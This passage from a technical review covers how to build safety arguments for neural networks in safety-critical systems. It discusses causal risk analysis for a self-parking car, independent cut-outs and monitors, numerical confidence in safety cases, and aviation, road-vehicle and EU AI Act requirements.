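*Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) builds uncertainty estimates into a safety argument for a car that parks itself. A neural network detects obstacles, and the car brakes if one is too close. The safety requirement is that the car must not, while moving, collide with a pedestrian.

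The method starts with a fault tree, which traces the hazard, a collision, back through its possible causes to conditions that the car can measure, such as rain, fog, lighting and speed. The researchers then convert the fault tree into a Bayesian network of linked probability tables, which combines these conditions with three kinds of evidence: how completely the data cover the relevant scenarios, how uncertain the detector is according to Monte Carlo dropout, and how adequate the tests were. While the car drives, the program enters the current conditions into the network and updates the confidence in each part of the argument.

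In CARLA, a driving simulator, the program produced confidence scores as the weather changed. The study did not compare these scores with how often the detector actually found pedestrians, so it shows that the calculation works in a running system but gives no reason to trust a particular score.

Several of the inputs are also weak. Experts supply many of the initial probabilities. Data completeness is measured as the number of relevant examples divided by the size of the data set, so 2,000 copies of one rainy photograph count as much as 2,000 different rainy photographs. Adding photographs of empty car parks lowers the score, even though the data set still contains all the relevant examples it had before. Monte Carlo dropout has the same fault as in the two-sensor example, where its error bar did not depend on how well the data determined the weights.

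The study also used simulated runs to refine the conditions in which the car may operate, but the published rules contradict each other. When the sun is high enough and the lighting and fog are within limits, one rule excludes all speeds above about 44 km/h, while another permits speeds above about 57 km/h if there is little or no rain. A car travelling at 60 km/h in dry weather would then be both permitted and excluded. Engineers would need to check such rules by hand before using them in a safety argument.

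The most useful part of the study is its link from hazards to measurable conditions. This link gives the developer a reason to examine the detector in fog or low sun, whereas the developer could not tell from an uncertainty score alone which conditions matter.

### Scrutiny of the network and coverage of the hazards

Supporters argue that these analyses let assessors scrutinise a network's behaviour. For the vessel, three derivatives and a short calculation exposed the network's dangerous response to a broken wire, which high average accuracy would have hidden. An assessor who knows that the network ignores the stirrer can ask the developer to justify this.

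Critics reply that the analyses describe the model and cannot show that the specification or the data cover the hazards. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) write in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that a traditional safety case depends on the system behaving as specified and on someone having analysed all the hazards. A sensitivity score helps with neither if the specification omits a dangerous condition. For example, if pressure is not one of the network's inputs, it has no sensitivity score, however much it affects the vessel.

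The two positions are compatible, because a bad result is much stronger evidence than a good one. A simulated fault that overheats the vessel refutes the claim of fault tolerance whatever the quality of the data, but a hundred harmless simulated faults support the claim only for faults like those. A list of high-ranking inputs that looks sensible is also weak support. Developers should therefore start from the hazard analysis and use the network analyses to try to disprove each claim.

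### Adding a monitor or backup

An independent monitor lets the developer make a weaker claim about the network's reliability. Suppose a hard-wired cut-out with its own sensor switches the vessel's heater off at 215 °C and fails on one demand in 1,000. If the network gives a dangerous estimate once in 10,000 hours and the two fail independently, the vessel overheats once in 10 million hours. Supporting that rate for the network alone would take 30 million failure-free hours, or about 3,400 years on one vessel. With the cut-out, the network needs only the 30,000 failure-free hours calculated earlier.

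The developer now has to support the claim that the network and the cut-out fail independently. If the cut-out's sensor is in the same wall, a deposit can stop both systems from detecting overheating. If deposits cause 1% of the network's dangerous errors, the vessel overheats about eleven times as often as the simple multiplication suggests. A cut-out that measures something else, such as pressure, would be better protected against deposits.

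The network's errors must also not trigger the cut-out too often. If the network makes one dangerous estimate in 10,000 hours, the cut-out acts slightly less than once a year. At one in 1,000 hours, it acts nearly nine times a year, which is too often for the table of safety integrity levels based on failures per demand to apply. *Safety and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, by Bacciu, Carta and colleagues, describes a classification drafted for an ISO/IEC report that has a separate category for AI like this, which is not part of a safety function but can increase the demand on one.

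Stopping a system to prevent an unsafe action can itself create a hazard. *Enhancing Sensitivity Analysis in a Safety Case Argument* (Hobbs, Joyce and Lapenna, 2025) gives the example of a train whose main computer calculates when to apply power or brakes. A separate monitor makes a coarser calculation and stops the train if a command looks unsafe. But another train may run into the stopped one, so the safety case needs claims about the main computer's reliability even though the monitor prevents its unsafe commands from taking effect.

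Some systems can restrict the network instead of stopping. Bacciu and colleagues propose a network that estimates a passenger's stress and chooses the driving style of an automated car. If the network is not robust enough in the current conditions, the system disables the sporty style and allows only the relaxed one. They assess robustness by calculating limits on the network's output for disturbed versions of a reference set of recordings. The result depends on how many kinds of road and weather the set covers, and the developer will overestimate robustness if they also used the set in training.

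### Putting numbers on confidence in the argument

A safety case may contain dozens of claims, and its readers will want to know how much doubt at the bottom affects the conclusion at the top. One approach assigns a probability to every piece of evidence and to every link in the argument. Hobbs and colleagues illustrate it with an algorithm that has both test results and a formal proof. They are 90% confident that the test results are right, but consider that correct results would support the claim with a strength of only 17%. They are 50% confident in the proof, because nobody has checked it, and would accept it fully if it were right. For independent pieces of evidence with confidence xᵢ and link strength vᵢ, the confidence in the claim is

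P = 1 − (1 − k) Πᵢ (1 − xᵢvᵢ)

where k is any confidence that does not come from the evidence. With k = 0 this gives

1 − (1 − 0.9 × 0.17)(1 − 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.58

Sensitivity analysis of the argument changes one number at a time. Complete confidence in the test results would raise the total only to 0.59, while complete confidence in the proof would raise it to 1. The developer should therefore have the proof checked before doing more tests.

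Hobbs and colleagues extend this to causes of doubt that affect several branches at once. They took a safety case for the train, with 58 claims and 42 pieces of evidence, and recorded who had produced and approved each document and when. Their program detected that one engineer had approved a 29-page report in under three hours. She had also approved almost all the other verification reports, and doubting her approvals reduced confidence in the top claim by 67.68%. A similar search of the vessel's safety case might show that the sensitivity indices, the novelty monitor and the error bars all depend on the same plant recordings.

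They acknowledge two common objections. Experts find it hard to give consistent, accurate confidence levels, and the software turns rough guesses into a falsely precise total. They reply that they treat the numbers as starting points and look only at relative changes. This only partly answers the objections, because relative changes also depend on the guesses. In the example of the algorithm, discarding the test results reduces confidence by 13%. If the initial confidence in the proof had been 20% instead of 50%, the reduction would have been 38%. Reporting a drop of 67.68% also invites the objection about false precision.

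Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, use subjective logic, which separates disbelief from lack of knowledge. For r favourable and s unfavourable observations,

belief = r / (r + s + 2)

disbelief = s / (r + s + 2)

uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

Before any observations, the uncertainty is 1. After 20 successful tests, belief is 0.91 and uncertainty is 0.09. A single probability can't show how much evidence there is, since 50% could mean either evenly balanced evidence or none.

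In Herd and colleagues' worked example, each link in the argument has a belief of 0.95. With realistic evidence, the belief in the top claim is 0.74. Perfect evidence raises it only to 0.86, because each step in the argument reduces it. If each link had a belief of 0.99, the figure for perfect evidence would be about 0.97, so the result depends heavily on a number that someone has to choose. Herd and colleagues also vary the belief in an assumption and recalculate the belief in the top claim, which shows how much the argument depends on that assumption.

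Shared evidence causes a serious problem. If two branches cite the same 20 tests and the method treats the branches as independent, it counts 40 successes and nearly halves the uncertainty without any new information. Herd and colleagues concede that real arguments often violate the independence assumption, for example when several measures use the same data set or model. They also note that the method requires many expert judgements and that few practitioners use such methods. For now, these calculations are more useful for finding weak links than for deciding whether a system is safe enough.

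### What current rules ask for

Aviation has some of the most detailed proposals. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer summarise the guidance of EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency. Developers have to choose suitable performance measures, test the network on independent data that reflect operating conditions, and examine its response to small disturbances and abnormal situations. They also have to give a numerical bound on how well the network generalises, such as the guarantee Paven describes.

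EASA will at first accept only networks trained on labelled examples before use, and will exclude them from components at the two most demanding assurance levels, A and B. It also does not lower a network's assurance level merely because the network is part of a larger system. A developer therefore can't assume that a monitor makes the network less critical.

The United States is developing its approach from individual projects. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe a small network from Collins Aerospace that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots. Collins and the Federal Aviation Administration chose it because it only advises, and they agreed on what evidence would show compliance. The agency's first approvals will cover only networks that stop learning before deployment, so neither regulator's initial approach would allow a network like the one in NASA's F-15.

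EASA's rules are not yet final. EASA explains that its first formal proposal sets out detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the part of the EU AI Act that contains Article 15. Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. EASA also took comments on a third issue of its guidance until 12 August 2026, and in September it still described that issue as "proposed" (EASA, 2026).

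The joint industry standard, to be published as ARP6983 by SAE International and ED-324 by the European body EUROCAE, is late. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) were aiming to publish it in June 2026. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, now lists it as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026. Supporting material, including an analysis of reinforcement learning, is due in June 2027.

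ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. It addresses the risk of inadequate outputs from an AI component as well as the risk of ordinary faults, and ISO (2024) connects it to ISO 26262, the industry's existing functional safety standard. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue before there is agreement on a full standard.

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) applies across industries and covers both AI inside a safety function and conventional safety functions that guard equipment controlled by AI. As a technical report, it gives guidance but sets no requirements. According to Bacciu and colleagues, its draft sorted AI technology into three classes: technology for which existing safety standards are sufficient, technology that needs additional methods, and technology for which no known set of methods is sufficient.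 They place deep networks in the third class. A developer might argue that a small network with a few physical inputs, such as the vessel's, belongs in the second because a verifier can cover its operating range. A technical specification on the same subject, TS 22440, is in preparation. The comment period on the draft of its third part, which has the same title as the 2024 report, closed on 11 April 2026.

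Article 15 of the EU AI Act is legally binding but general. It sets no numerical limits and does not require error bars. High-risk systems must maintain an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. The instructions for use must state the level of accuracy and how the provider measured it. The system must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, which a provider may achieve through redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans. Where appropriate, the provider must also protect the system against adversarial inputs.

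These duties were due to apply from August 2026 or August 2027, depending on the type of system. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amending law had moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including safety components in the supply of gas, heating or electricity. The later date applies to AI in products regulated by EU product safety law.
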